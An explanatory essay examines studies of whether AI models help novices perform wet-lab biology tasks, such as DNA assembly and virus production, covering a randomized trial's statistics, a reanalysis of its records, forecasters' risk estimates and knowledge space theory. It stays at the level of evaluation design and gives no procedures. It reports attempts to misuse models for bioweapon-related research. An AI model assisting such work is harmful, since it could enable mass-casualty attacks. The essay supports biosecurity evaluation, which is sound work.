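The trial is more informative about the difference between the groups' success rates than about their ratio. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +7 percentage points, far short of the 22-point rise the researchers had planned for. This is fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not enable a large share of novices to complete this work in eight weeks. But the interval for the ratio is so wide that AI could have cut the success rate to a quarter or more than doubled it, so the trial provides little evidence against the possibility that AI made a rare success twice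 as common.

Success was also concentrated in a few people. If passing DNA assembly had been unrelated to passing virus production, about 2% of the control group, or one or two people, would have passed both, but at least five did. In the AI group, about two people would have been expected to pass both, and at least four did. Some participants evidently had more of whatever the tasks required, whether ability, persistence or earlier learning. Ability seems to be part of it, because among the 127 participants who took a reasoning test at the end, each additional standard deviation in score was associated with nearly double the odds of success at cell culture. The researchers found no sign that the AI's effect varied with reasoning score or prior experience in biology, but a trial this size could easily have missed such a difference.

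### Scoring how far people got

Pass-or-fail scoring hides partial progress, so Hong and colleagues also divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. The AI group had a higher completion rate than the control group on 21 of the steps, all but the final step of DNA assembly. The Active Site summary lists the same exception but gives the count as 16 of 17, apparently because it divides the work more coarsely.

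To analyse these records, the researchers used ordinal scoring, in which each person's score is the furthest step they reached. "Ordinal" means that only the order counts. Reaching step 4 is better than reaching step 2, but nobody has to assume that it is twice as good or that all steps are equally hard. An invented example with 100 people in each group shows what this adds:

| Furthest point reached | Without AI | With AI |
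|---|---|---|
| Stopped at step 1 | 60 | 40 |
| Stopped at step 2 | 30 | 50 |
| Finished at step 3 | 10 | 10 |

Ten people in each group succeeded, so the groups are tied on a pass-or-fail measure. But 60 people with AI got past the first step, compared with 40 without it. If both groups had another month, the AI group might well finish ahead.

The statistical model behind the analysis summarises the AI's effect on a whole task in one number, θ:

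odds of getting past step *k* with AI = θ × odds of getting past step *k* without AI, for every step *k*

A θ above 1 means that people with AI tend to get further. The estimated probability that θ was above 1 ranged from 81% to 96% across the tasks. This is suggestive evidence that AI helped on each task, and better evidence than the pass rates provide.

Measuring steps can show more than measuring only final results, because more people reach them. Among 77 people, doubling the odds of success produces about 13 extra successes if the starting success rate is 50%, but only about four if it is 6.6%, which is hard to distinguish from luck.

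The count of 21 out of 22 is still weaker evidence than it sounds, because the steps are not independent of each other as coin tosses are. Everyone who reaches step 5 has passed through the earlier steps, so a group that leads at the start of a task will tend to stay ahead. People with AI were more likely to begin the tasks, which could have put them ahead at several later steps even if the AI had given no further help.

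Using one value of θ for a whole task also has, on a smaller scale, the same problem as a single overall score. In the invented example, AI multiplies the odds of getting past step 1 by 2.25 but does not change the odds of finishing. A model with only one θ would give an estimate somewhere in between, which would not show that all the help came early. The counts for each step are more useful here than that estimate.

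The trial's own counts for DNA assembly follow a similar pattern. In the AI group, 22 people reached the researchers' intermediate milestone, compared with 18 in the control group. But 12 of those 22 finished the task, compared with 14 of the 18. The AI may have hindered people on the last stretch, or some people may have reached the milestone only because they had AI, and would have found the rest harder in any case.

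An earlier step is not always a prerequisite for a later one. In virus production, 14 people in the AI group passed the task but only 10 met its milestone, so at least four passed without meeting it, perhaps partly because the researchers had lowered the final pass mark. They used an easier intermediate mark in the 22-step analysis. The milestone was a reasonable sign of progress, but a map that showed it as a prerequisite would be wrong.

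### Tasks that opened only after others

Participants chose what to work on, within three limits. They had to reach a minimum standard on the warm-up, or spend ten days trying, before they could move on. They had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production, which needs living cells. The RNA task opened only in the second half of the trial, for logistical reasons.

These rules were practical, but they make it hard to tell how much the AI helped with any single task. In the clearest case, virus production, 53 people in the AI group qualified to try the task by succeeding at cell culture, compared with 42 in the control group. Of those who qualified, 26% succeeded with AI and 21% without it. If the 53 people in the AI group had succeeded at the control group's 21% rate, almost 15% of the whole AI group would still have succeeded, compared with 11.8% of the whole control group.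 Nearly half of the apparent benefit in virus production could therefore have come from help with cell culture.

Comparing only the people who qualified does not solve this. Random assignment made the full groups alike, but not necessarily the 53 and the 42 who qualified. If AI helped some weaker participants pass cell culture, the AI group would have started virus production with more people likely to fail, and the comparison would understate how much AI helped with that task. The AI group also passed cell culture sooner, which left more time for virus production. Time spent on one task was not available for another, so help with cell culture could even have changed the results for DNA assembly.

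Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these influences. Their whole-group figures support a broader causal claim about how access to AI changed the share of people who eventually passed each task under the trial's rules. But those figures cannot show which task, or which missing piece of knowledge, the AI helped with.

Splitting a trial into segments, as Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend, would give a clearer answer because every participant would attempt every part. The Boston-area trial did this for virus production, which participants could attempt with supplied DNA whether or not they had assembled any themselves. But the more help of this kind the organisers give, the less a trial shows about whether someone could carry out a project from beginning to end. No participant in the Boston-area trial did so. Passing all three core tasks meant passing three separate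 tests in a laboratory that others had equipped and stocked.

### More AI use, but no clear gain from it

People in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but some barely used the models. 40% never uploaded an image, though doing so might have helped them find out what was going wrong. Heavier users did not do significantly better at cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence that more use does not simply bring more success.

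It is weak evidence. Each extra standard deviation of AI use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success, with a confidence interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so a substantial benefit remains possible. The researchers also did not assign people to use the AI more or less. People whose cells keep dying have more reason to ask for help, which could hide a real benefit.

In exit surveys, both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may convey some laboratory skills better than text does. But YouTube was compared with each AI model separately, so people who found AI helpful may have split their votes between several models. The control group could also watch demonstrations on YouTube, so the trial measured only what AI added to them.

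Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI came to think it was helping them less, while participants without it grew more confident that it would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration throughout, so the AI users were probably disappointed with the models rather than with laboratory work in general.

### Laboratory evidence since then

The models in this trial are now well over a year old. In reflections published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, one of the trial's authors proposes running such trials about every six months. Developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, which is too short for a laboratory study, and four new frontier models came out while this trial was running. At $1.9 million, the trial cost less than some written tests of biological knowledge. Finding people to run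 it was harder than paying for it, since it took the full attention of a team of four for more than a year.

The same author is unsure whether trials like this understate or overstate AI's effect in the world. They may understate it because participants can take a long time to learn to use a model well, and other developers may later build tools that make it more useful. But this trial also spared participants the work of setting up a laboratory and obtaining materials, which could make the effect look larger than it would be in practice.

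As of early December 2026, no laboratory trial of models from 2026 appears to have been published, with either novices or trained scientists. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the earlier trial's transcripts in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and expect that future studies with newer models could find more uplift.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also studied novices in laboratories, but has released few details. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes its conclusion that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with access to AI. That conclusion does not measure uplift without a success rate for a comparison group, since more than half of Active Site's control group also succeeded at cell culture. Hong and colleagues class the institute's work and an earlier Anthropic pilot among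 laboratory studies that were very small, short or both.

According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with AI as for people with only the internet. This much-quoted figure measures success at writing protocols, not carrying them out, although the institute did confirm in a laboratory that some AI-generated protocols could work. Because the figure is an odds ratio, the success rate rose by a smaller factor. UK AISI says it aims to publish more of its research on how people use models in laboratory work.

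Any repeat of the larger trial will at least start from a known baseline of 6.6%. A piece written for METR uses a rise of 15 percentage points as an example of what a future trial might find. A trial of the same size would detect a rise that large from this baseline about four times in five.

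## What records and transcripts show about where novices got stuck

Active Site kept its participants' requests for materials, laboratory notebooks, search histories and conversations with AI models. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues at RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio used these records to investigate why AI had not helped novices with one task, DNA assembly. Of the public work so far, their reanalysis comes closest to studying which gap an AI model failed to fill.

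The AI group did slightly worse than the control group at this task. The lack of benefit is puzzling because the task begins with work at a computer. Participants had to choose the right materials from a stock that also held wrong ones, and then a method for combining them, before they started the physical work.

Judging by the trial's published counts, novices seemed to get stuck on the physical work. In the AI group, 60 people requested materials, and the trial's records listed 56 of them as requesting the right ones. Only 12 finished the task, so 44 people seemed to have failed in the laboratory despite having the right materials. This would fit the view of Romero-Severson and colleagues that a lack of skill stops untrained people in biology more often than a lack of knowledge does.

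### What people requested and what they used

Many of the 56 had requested several items, with the right ones among them. That is sensible for someone who is unsure, but it means a participant could pass this step without knowing which items to use. Hong and colleagues had defined the step as requesting the correct materials, so passing it is a poor guide to whether someone started the physical work with a plan that could succeed.

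Rodriguez and colleagues therefore went through the notebooks and recorded which materials each person used in their last attempt before they gave up or the trial ended. They chose this stage because everything later depended on it, they expected a model with enough information to get it right, and the notebooks made the outcome fairly easy to check.

They found that 27 of the 60 had used a combination that could not work, including the four already counted as wrong in the trial. Four more had the right materials but used an unsuitable method, which left 29 who could have succeeded.

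| AI group | Original coding | After recoding |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 77 | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Made the right selection | 56 | 33 |
| Also chose a workable method | – | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Apparent success rate at the hands-on stage | 12 of 56 (21%) | 12 of 29 (41%) |

The number of successes is the same in both columns, but the failures are classified differently. Of the 65 people who did not succeed, 17 never requested materials, 31 ended with a selection or method that could not work, and 17 failed despite a workable plan. The original coding put 44 people in that last group.

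These counts no longer support the claim that manual skill was the main barrier in this task, because more people fell short at a stage they could have completed on a computer. Manual skill may still have been a large obstacle, since more than half of those with a workable plan failed. The 17 who never requested materials were not necessarily stuck, because participants could choose which tasks to work on and some left the trial early.

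The trial's results also suggest that more than 12 people could do the physical work. Success required two finished products with essentially no errors. The intermediate milestone required only one, with a few errors allowed, and 22 people in the AI group reached it, so all 22 got the physical procedure to work at least once.

The planning mistakes also affected the trial's main outcome, which required completing all three core tasks. DNA assembly was one of them, so those 31 people could not have counted as successes however well they did on the other two.

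### Why 41% may be too high

An overall success rate can always be split into stages. For the 60 people who requested materials:

overall success rate = share who had a workable plan × success rate among those people

20% = 48% × 41%

The arithmetic is correct, but the last figure describes only the 29 people who got the plan right. It does not show how the other 31 would have done if given the right plan, because people who plan well may also be good at hands-on work.

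The baking example from the first section can show how large the error might be. Suppose 100 bakers must scale a recipe and then knead the dough. Half of them are careful, and 80% of these get the arithmetic right and 60% knead well. The other half rush, and 20% get the arithmetic right and 10% knead well. For simplicity, assume the two skills are unrelated within each half.

Then 40 careful bakers and 10 hasty ones start kneading with the right quantities. The careful bakers produce 24 good loaves and the hasty ones produce one, so the success rate at the kneading stage is 50%. But if an AI model gave all 100 bakers the right quantities, only 35 would produce a good loaf, because most of the extra bakers starting to knead with the right quantities would be hasty.

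Something similar probably happened in the trial, where successes at different tasks were concentrated in a few people. Rodriguez and colleagues recognise the problem and say only that the success rate at the hands-on stage "could be as high as" 41%. If none of the 31 would have succeeded even with a workable plan, the rate would be 12 out of 60, or 20%. The true rate is likely between the two figures, unless the people who planned badly were unusually good at the hands-on work.

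That range allows very different conclusions about AI. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people in the AI group (32%) would have passed, compared with 18% of the control group, for a risk ratio of about 1.75. If the right plan had made no difference to the 31, the ratio would have stayed at 0.85. The 41% is also imprecise because it comes from only 29 people, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 26% to 59%.

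Coding only the last attempt could also skew the figure in either direction. A novice who used the right materials early on, failed through clumsiness and then switched to the wrong ones would be counted as having chosen badly. Another who worked out the right materials in the final week and had time for only one try would be counted as having failed at the physical work.

The 17 failures with a workable plan were not necessarily failures of manual skill either. A participant with steady hands could still ruin the work by following a wrong instruction about quantities or timing. The "hands-on stage" covers everything after the choice of materials and method, and the counts do not break it down further.

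### How much rests on the recoding

The team recoded the records after the trial's results were known, so hindsight could have influenced the coding. SecureBio had also taken a public position nine days earlier, when *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues, 2026) argued that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on novices' lack of laboratory experience. Mak worked on both pieces.

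This is a reason for someone else to check the coding, but not to dismiss it. The task had a known correct answer, so deciding whether a notebook matched it took less judgement than rating the quality of a plan would. Modest errors would also have little effect on the result. If the team had wrongly counted five people as using unworkable materials, the success rate at the hands-on stage would be 12 out of 34, or 35%, still well above 21%.

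The reanalysis covers only one task, so it can't show that knowledge matters more than skill in biology as a whole. The team picked a stage where they expected AI to be particularly useful, which means it is not a fair sample of laboratory work. Cell culture depends much more on handling and observation, and a similar recoding there might reclassify few failures or none.

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking of any AI safety evaluation what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. The recoding measured what people used in their last attempt, so it supports a claim about how many of them had an unworkable plan. Explaining why they had one requires other evidence, such as the transcripts.

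### Was wrong advice to blame?

Rodriguez and colleagues report that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, which Hong and colleagues had already noticed when they read the transcripts. Participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for DNA assembly they needed the model to analyse DNA sequences and recommend specific materials, and it often got these wrong.

The AI group led at cell culture but not at DNA assembly, which fits that account. Neither difference was statistically significant, though, and the tasks differ in many other ways.

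The same recoding is missing for the control group, so the AI group's recoded counts can't show whether the models improved novices' choice of materials, worsened it or made no difference. The control group faced the same choice without advice from AI, and some of its members must have chosen wrongly too. If they did so about as often as the AI group, the models were no better than the internet at this stage. If they did so less often, the models may have steered people towards bad choices. If they did so more often, the models helped with the choice, and the AI group lost its advantage later.

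Hong and colleagues found that the AI group first requested materials sooner, but that the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates. This suggests that the models helped people start sooner but not choose better materials. However, the comparison relied on the original coding, in which a long list of requests could count as correct, so it doesn't show how often each group used the wrong materials.

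Even within the AI group, it is hard to tell how much wrong advice hurt performance. Some people may have ignored good advice, and others may have recovered from bad advice. Comparing people who got good answers with people who got bad ones would have the same selection problem, because people who ask better questions may also be better at the rest of the task.

The quality of novices' questions may explain part of the gap between the models' test scores and their usefulness in the laboratory. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to METR (2026). But experts write such test questions in technical language and include the relevant details. A novice may not know which details to include, recognise a wrong answer, or know what to ask next.

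A person can therefore lack the knowledge needed to get help as well as the knowledge needed for the task. In DNA assembly, a model could give correct advice only if the participant supplied enough information about the materials and the goal. A wrong choice might mean that the model could not do the analysis or that it lacked this information. A more capable model would fix the first problem, but the second would persist unless the model prompted the participant for the missing information or the participant learned to provide it.

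When Rodriguez and colleagues looked at newer models, they found that those from 2026 avoid several of the serious errors that participants had received from the models in the trial. The older models also handled poorly written prompts much less well. For novices, better handling of poor prompts could matter as much as better accuracy, because it reduces how much they must know before they can get useful help.

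SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes a separate test of models working without novices. Every model, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both from 2026, outperformed the median human expert on all three computer-based tasks. A current model plausibly would have given many of the 31 participants a workable plan. But the test could not measure whether they would have asked for a plan clearly enough, trusted it over a worse suggestion, or managed the physical work that followed.

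## What practitioners and forecasters say about these studies

People who run uplift studies describe problems that adding participants would not solve, although it would make the results more precise. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 of these people in July and August 2025 and sorted the problems into ten kinds. Only one worked for an AI company, so the interviews are weaker evidence about developers' own trials. Seven of the studies discussed in the interviews examined how a model might help an attacker in the worst case.

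### Models, tools and users that change

A developer can update an AI model at any time, often without announcing it, whereas a drug stays the same throughout a clinical trial. One interviewee preparing a cybersecurity study found that a model had begun to refuse far more requests and that the earlier version was no longer available.

If some participants use an old version of a model while others use a new one, the AI group no longer receives a single treatment. If everyone switches at once, the comparison with the control group stays fair, but the trial measures the effect of a changing set of models. The models changed during Active Site's trial, where GPT-5 became available for the last two weeks. Paskov and colleagues suggest that developers could guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study.

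The control group's tools change as well, because AI features keep spreading into search engines and everyday software. One interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem, in which small changes to the baseline hide a large change in what people can do. Suppose 10% of people succeed at a task with ordinary tools and 20% succeed with a leading AI model. Two years later, the figures are 25% and 30%. The measured uplift has halved, from 10 percentage points to 5, although more people can now do the task with either set of tools. Anyone worried about misuse would need both success rates, not just the gap between them.

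Participants also differ in how well they use AI. The interviewee from an AI company expected complete beginners to show little uplift, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of learning to use the tools. Another interviewee complained that studies often conflate how well people use a model now with how well they would after several more years of practice. A decision to release a model depends partly on how well people will use it in the future, which a trial with a few hours of training does not measure. Researchers can test participants' AI skills beforehand and balance them between the groups, which makes the comparison fairer but does not show what years of practice would do.

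### Control groups that use AI anyway

Patients in a drug trial usually cannot get the drug elsewhere, but someone in an internet-only group can open a chatbot in seconds. If a share *c* of the control group secretly uses AI and benefits as much as the AI group does, then:

measured difference = (1 − *c*) × true difference

If one person in five cheats, a true difference of 10 percentage points shrinks to 8. Researchers would need over 50% more participants to have the same chance of detecting it.

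Interviewees suggested blocking AI sites on the network, lending out restricted laptops and monitoring what the control group does. They also proposed an amnesty after the study, so that people could admit to using AI and the researchers could exclude their data. But struggling participants may be the most likely to cheat, so excluding those who did could make the control group look more able than it was. Rewarding success makes participants' motivation more realistic, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

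### Sharing tasks between studies

Many teams invent their tasks from scratch. Interviewees proposed shared task libraries that several organisations would contribute to and experts would check for realism and difficulty. They also recommended scoring each part of a complex task separately.

A shared library could prevent planning errors like the one that weakened Active Site's trial. If an earlier study had used the same tasks with similar novices, the researchers could have based their plans on measured success rates.

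Paskov and colleagues warn that standard tasks may lead researchers to study what is easy to measure instead of what matters. Tasks that many teams reuse are also more likely to leak. A few of Zhang and colleagues' participants, for example, found test questions online. In hazardous fields, access to a shared task library would also need to be restricted for safety.

These remedies would make trials easier to compare, but none of the ten kinds of problem concerns which parts of the subject each participant already knew.

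### What to fix before a trial starts

A trial with five unrelated outcomes, each tested at the usual 5% level, has a 23% chance of producing at least one false positive even if the AI does nothing. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore recommends that researchers publicly register certain choices before they collect data:

- one main outcome, and the smallest effect on it that would matter in practice
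- each hypothesis, with the expected direction and size of the effect
- the subgroups they will compare
- the scoring criteria and the rules for excluding participants
- how they think the AI will help, and how that help might fail

They should later report any departures from the plan, and say which analyses they added after seeing the data.

The paper also recommends a stricter significance threshold for new claims about AI's effects, *p* < 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. It suggests planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when earlier studies offer no guide. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size at the stricter threshold, a trial would need about 170 to 300 people per group, while Active Site's trial had 77 in one group and 76 in the other.

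This threshold suits a scientific claim better than an early warning. The paper partly allows for this by treating *p*-values as a continuous measure of evidence. Researchers would report a weaker result as "suggestive", with its effect size and confidence interval, rather than dismiss it as non-significant.

Results should also be stated with their limits. Active Site's main result, written in the paper's template, would read roughly as follows: among novices, access to mid-2025 models changed the success rate at three core tasks by −1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval about −10 to +7), compared with the internet alone, over eight weeks.

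Two of the paper's recommendations directly concern missing knowledge. Researchers should measure participants' ability in the field before assigning them to groups, preferably with a test as well as self-reports. They should also write down how they expect AI to change the outcome, such as by making up for a lack of expertise. If a trial then finds no uplift, they can check which step failed. But the paper estimates that testing whether the effect differs between subgroups takes about four times as many participants as testing the overall effect. Comparing people with many different gaps in knowledge this way would quickly become impractical.

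The guidelines are a proposal, and nobody has yet tested whether following them improves AI studies. They also call for full disclosure of funding, especially from AI companies whose products are being tested. Hong and colleagues report that two funders, the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body founded by AI developers) and Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the trial's advisory board, which authorised publication. Funders were consulted on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

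### What forecasters expected from Active Site's trial

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports predictions that Parry, Williams and colleagues collected before Active Site's results were available, so that hindsight could not bias the answers. The respondents were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts). All of them predicted what share of each group in Active Site's study would complete the three core tasks.

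| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median forecast) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters (median forecast) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters.

The overall forecast of 12% for the internet-only group is compatible with the result, even though only five of 76 people (about 7%) succeeded. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from roughly 3% to 15%. The virologists' forecast of 30% is far above that range. For the AI group, the interval is about 2% to 13%, and the median forecast of all three groups of forecasters was too high.

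The virologists' forecasts imply that AI would raise novices' success rate by about 10 percentage points, and the superforecasters' imply about 8. These are differences between medians, so they are only a rough guide to what individuals expected, but the two groups seem to have expected similar help from AI. They disagreed mainly about how many novices would succeed without it, the question where a virologist's experience might seem most useful.

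There were only 17 virologists, so the gap between the groups could be due to chance. None of the differences that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant. Superforecasters also do not always do better than experts. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two did about equally well overall on 38 questions from a 2022 forecasting tournament.

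Besides judging the difficulty of the work, forecasters had to guess how hard the participants would try and how they would divide eight weeks between tasks. A virologist who understood exactly what a procedure requires could therefore still misjudge how many undergraduates would finish it.

Expert opinion is a poor substitute for a pilot study when researchers need to know how many novices will succeed. The errors can vary between tasks, so simply lowering every expert estimate would not correct them. Active Site's own planners were almost exactly right about cell culture but predicted more than three times as many successes as occurred on the other two core tasks. The forecasts did not test whether experts can identify which skills must come before others, so they are only indirect evidence about prerequisite maps that experts build.

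### How the result changed estimates of risk

Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that a human-caused disease outbreak, whether accidental or deliberate, would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage in 2028. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimates also moved closer together, though this may be partly because the forecasters had seen one another's predictions by then.

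A large effect in a future trial would change their minds more. If a repeat found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of outbreak risk would roughly double, to 0.7%.

Few expected such a result soon. The median forecast for the AI group was 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% if repeated in 2030. These forecasts may be too low. Parry and colleagues note that AI models' scores on written tests have risen faster than most forecasters expected.

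### Novices or experts?

Some critics think trials with novices measure the wrong thing. Experts know what to ask a model and can recognise a bad answer, so they may benefit from a new model long before novices do. On this view, a company that waits for novices to succeed will notice the danger too late.

Some past attackers also had scientific training. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway, had members with graduate degrees in science. US investigators blamed the 2001 anthrax letters on a government biodefence researcher.

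Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse of its models provides more recent evidence. According to WDBO, a US broadcaster, the report describes attempts to use the models for research that could have led to biological weapons. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* identifies the users as scientific researchers. These cases show that trained people are part of the problem, but not how large a part, since a company may find it easier to spot technical requests from experts than vague ones from novices.

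Whether experts benefit first probably depends on the task. An explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that scientifically knowledgeable people do not need AI to produce known biological threats, though specialised AI tools might help them design new ones. If so, a trial that tests known methods could find little uplift among experts because they can already do the work.

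The main reply to the critics is about numbers. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, counts about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 200 million others. The effect of AI on each group can be written as:

extra capable people = size of the group × rise in the share who can do the task

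A rise of ten percentage points would add 15,000 people among those with doctorates and two million among those with bachelor's degrees. The two increases would produce the same number of attempts only if the people with doctorates were more than 130 times as likely to try.

Righetti estimates that a ten-point rise in the success rate of people with bachelor's degrees at a hazardous virology task, combined with AI help in planning an attack, might increase the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity about a broader risk, a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people, and their median estimate was 0.3% a year. The median rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to do such a virology task, according to the Forecasting Research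 Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. All these figures rest heavily on judgement, and people's intentions are especially hard to estimate. Most people who gain the ability to cause harm evidently never want to use it. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and related fields each year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare.

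The numbers are a good reason to keep studying novices, but they do not resolve the worry about new kinds of weapon. Righetti distinguishes between spreading known skills to more people and increasing what the most skilled can do. Trials with novices measure only the spread. Anthropic has a separate threshold for new weapons. A model would cross it by letting a well-funded team do without one of the few hundred leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. The company's example of such a team includes people with recent doctorates from top programmes, so a trial with undergraduates would reveal little about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

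Trials with experts are harder to run. In reflections published by METR, one of the Active Site trial's authors calls for pilot studies now, but notes that expert teams are difficult to recruit and that success is hard to define when the research is new. The author also recommends that companies develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. Doing so would also reduce the danger of relying on novice trials that reveal a risk late.

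Many people fall between complete novice and expert. A biology graduate who has never worked in a laboratory and a technician who has never planned an experiment are both partly trained, but they would need different help from an AI model.

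## How knowledge space theory represents what a person is missing

On an ordinary test, the biology graduate and the technician might well get the same score. Knowledge space theory describes a person by the set of things they can do, not by a score. It works out which sets are possible from the order in which people can learn those things. Doignon and Falmagne (1985) introduced the theory as a foundation for computerised tests of knowledge. Its most prominent application is ALEKS, an online tutoring system for school and college subjects.

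### Items, states and prerequisites

An item is a type of problem, such as adding two fractions with the same denominator. A particular sum, such as 1/5 + 2/5, is an instance of that item. All the items in a subject together form its domain. Here is a small domain from school arithmetic:

- (a) adding whole numbers
- (b) multiplying whole numbers, which requires a
- (c) adding fractions with the same denominator, which requires a
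- (d) adding fractions with different denominators, which requires b and c

A person's knowledge state is the set of items that the person has mastered, meaning that they can solve such problems without help. Four items have 2⁴ = 16 subsets, but the prerequisites rule out ten of them. Nobody could be in {b}, for example, because that person would be able to multiply but not add. The six possible states are:

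∅, {a}, {a, b}, {a, c}, {a, b, c} and {a, b, c, d}

The symbol ∅ stands for the empty set, the state of someone who has mastered none of the items.

The collection of all possible states is the knowledge structure, which always includes ∅ and the full domain. A knowledge structure is a knowledge space if it is closed under union, which means merging any two states gives another state. For example, merging {a, b} with {a, c} gives {a, b, c}, which is on the list. *Introduction to Knowledge Spaces* (Falmagne, Doignon and colleagues, 1990) defends this condition by imagining a group of people who learn from one another over a long period. One of them could eventually know everything the group knows, so the structure should have a state for that person.

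The theory calls item *q* a prerequisite of item *t* if every state that contains *t* also contains *q*. The 1990 paper calls this the surmise relation, because an examiner who sees someone solve *t* can surmise that the person could also solve *q*. The inference can hold even when neither item logically depends on the other. For example, someone who can name five of the nine justices of the US Supreme Court can almost certainly name the vice president.

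A prerequisite in this sense may therefore be only a pattern in what people happen to know. Such a pattern is enough to shorten a test, but an uplift study has to identify what a learner must know first. If schools teach one topic before another only out of habit, a learner could skip the earlier topic, and an AI model that explained it would not have removed a real obstacle.

### Equal scores and different gaps

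People in the states {a, b} and {a, c} both score 2 out of 4, but one needs to learn about fractions and the other needs to learn to multiply. A lesson on c would leave the first person with only d to learn, but it wouldn't help the second, who already knows c.

Larger domains have many more such cases. *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces* (Doignon and Falmagne, 2015) gives an example from beginning algebra in which 37 items have 4,615 possible states. Of these, 217 contain exactly 25 items, so a person who scores 25 out of 37 could have any of 217 different sets of gaps.

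Their later work concentrates on learning spaces, which are knowledge structures that meet two conditions:

- Learning smoothness: if one state contains another, a person can get from the smaller to the larger by mastering one item at a time.
- Learning consistency: if a person in some state could learn an item next, then anyone who knows all that and more either knows the item already or could also learn it next.

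The arithmetic example meets both conditions. If people could only learn b and c together, the example would fail the smoothness condition, because no state would lie between {a} and {a, b, c}. Every learning space is also closed under union.

In a learning space, two short lists are enough to identify any state. The outer fringe contains the items a person is ready to learn, meaning that adding any one of them to the state gives another possible state. The inner fringe contains the items the person could have learned last, meaning that removing any one of them also leaves a possible state.

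| State | Inner fringe | Outer fringe |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | none | a |
| {a} | a | b, c |
| {a, b} | b | c |
| {a, c} | c | b |
| {a, b, c} | b, c | d |
| {a, b, c, d} | d | none |

No two rows have the same pair of fringes. Doignon and Falmagne call the general result the Fringe Theorem. It is convenient in large domains, where a state may contain hundreds of items but its fringes usually contain far fewer.

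The outer fringe contains only the missing items that a person is ready to learn next. Someone in {a, b} lacks both c and d but is ready only for c. If the map is right, explaining d to this person would not lead to mastery until they had learned c.

Knowledge states also give a precise meaning to the "gaps" in the first section's formula for the overall effect of AI. With a map, the formula can use the share of participants in each state instead of the share with each gap. A trial of teaching aids for item d could then find a large effect among people in {a, b, c} and none among people in {a}.

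### More than one way to reach an item

A simple chart of arrows gives each item a single set of prerequisites. Falmagne and colleagues call this "certainly absurd in general", even in mathematics. A student who can solve three linear equations in three unknowns may have used determinants, inverted a matrix or eliminated the unknowns one by one, so a correct answer is not enough to tell which method the student knows.

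The arithmetic example needs one more item to show how the theory handles this:

- (e) finding equivalent fractions on a printed chart, which requires none of the other items

With the chart, a person can replace 1/2 and 1/3 with 3/6 and 2/6 without multiplying, and then add them. Item d now requires c and *either* b *or* e. The theory represents the two routes by the smallest states that contain d, {a, b, c, d} and {a, c, d, e}. Doignon and Falmagne call these the atoms at d. Anyone who has mastered d has mastered every item in at least one of them. A diagram of ANDs and ORs can show the same information, and the 1985 paper proved that every knowledge space corresponds to exactly one such diagram of a particular kind.

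The enlarged domain has 13 possible states out of 32 subsets. The union of any two possible states is also possible, but their intersection may not be. For example, {a, b, c, d} and {a, c, d, e} are possible, but their intersection, {a, c, d}, is not, because someone in that state would have no way to find a common denominator. This is why the theory requires closure under union but not under intersection. A structure closed under both can always be drawn as a simple chart of arrows, which cannot show alternative routes.

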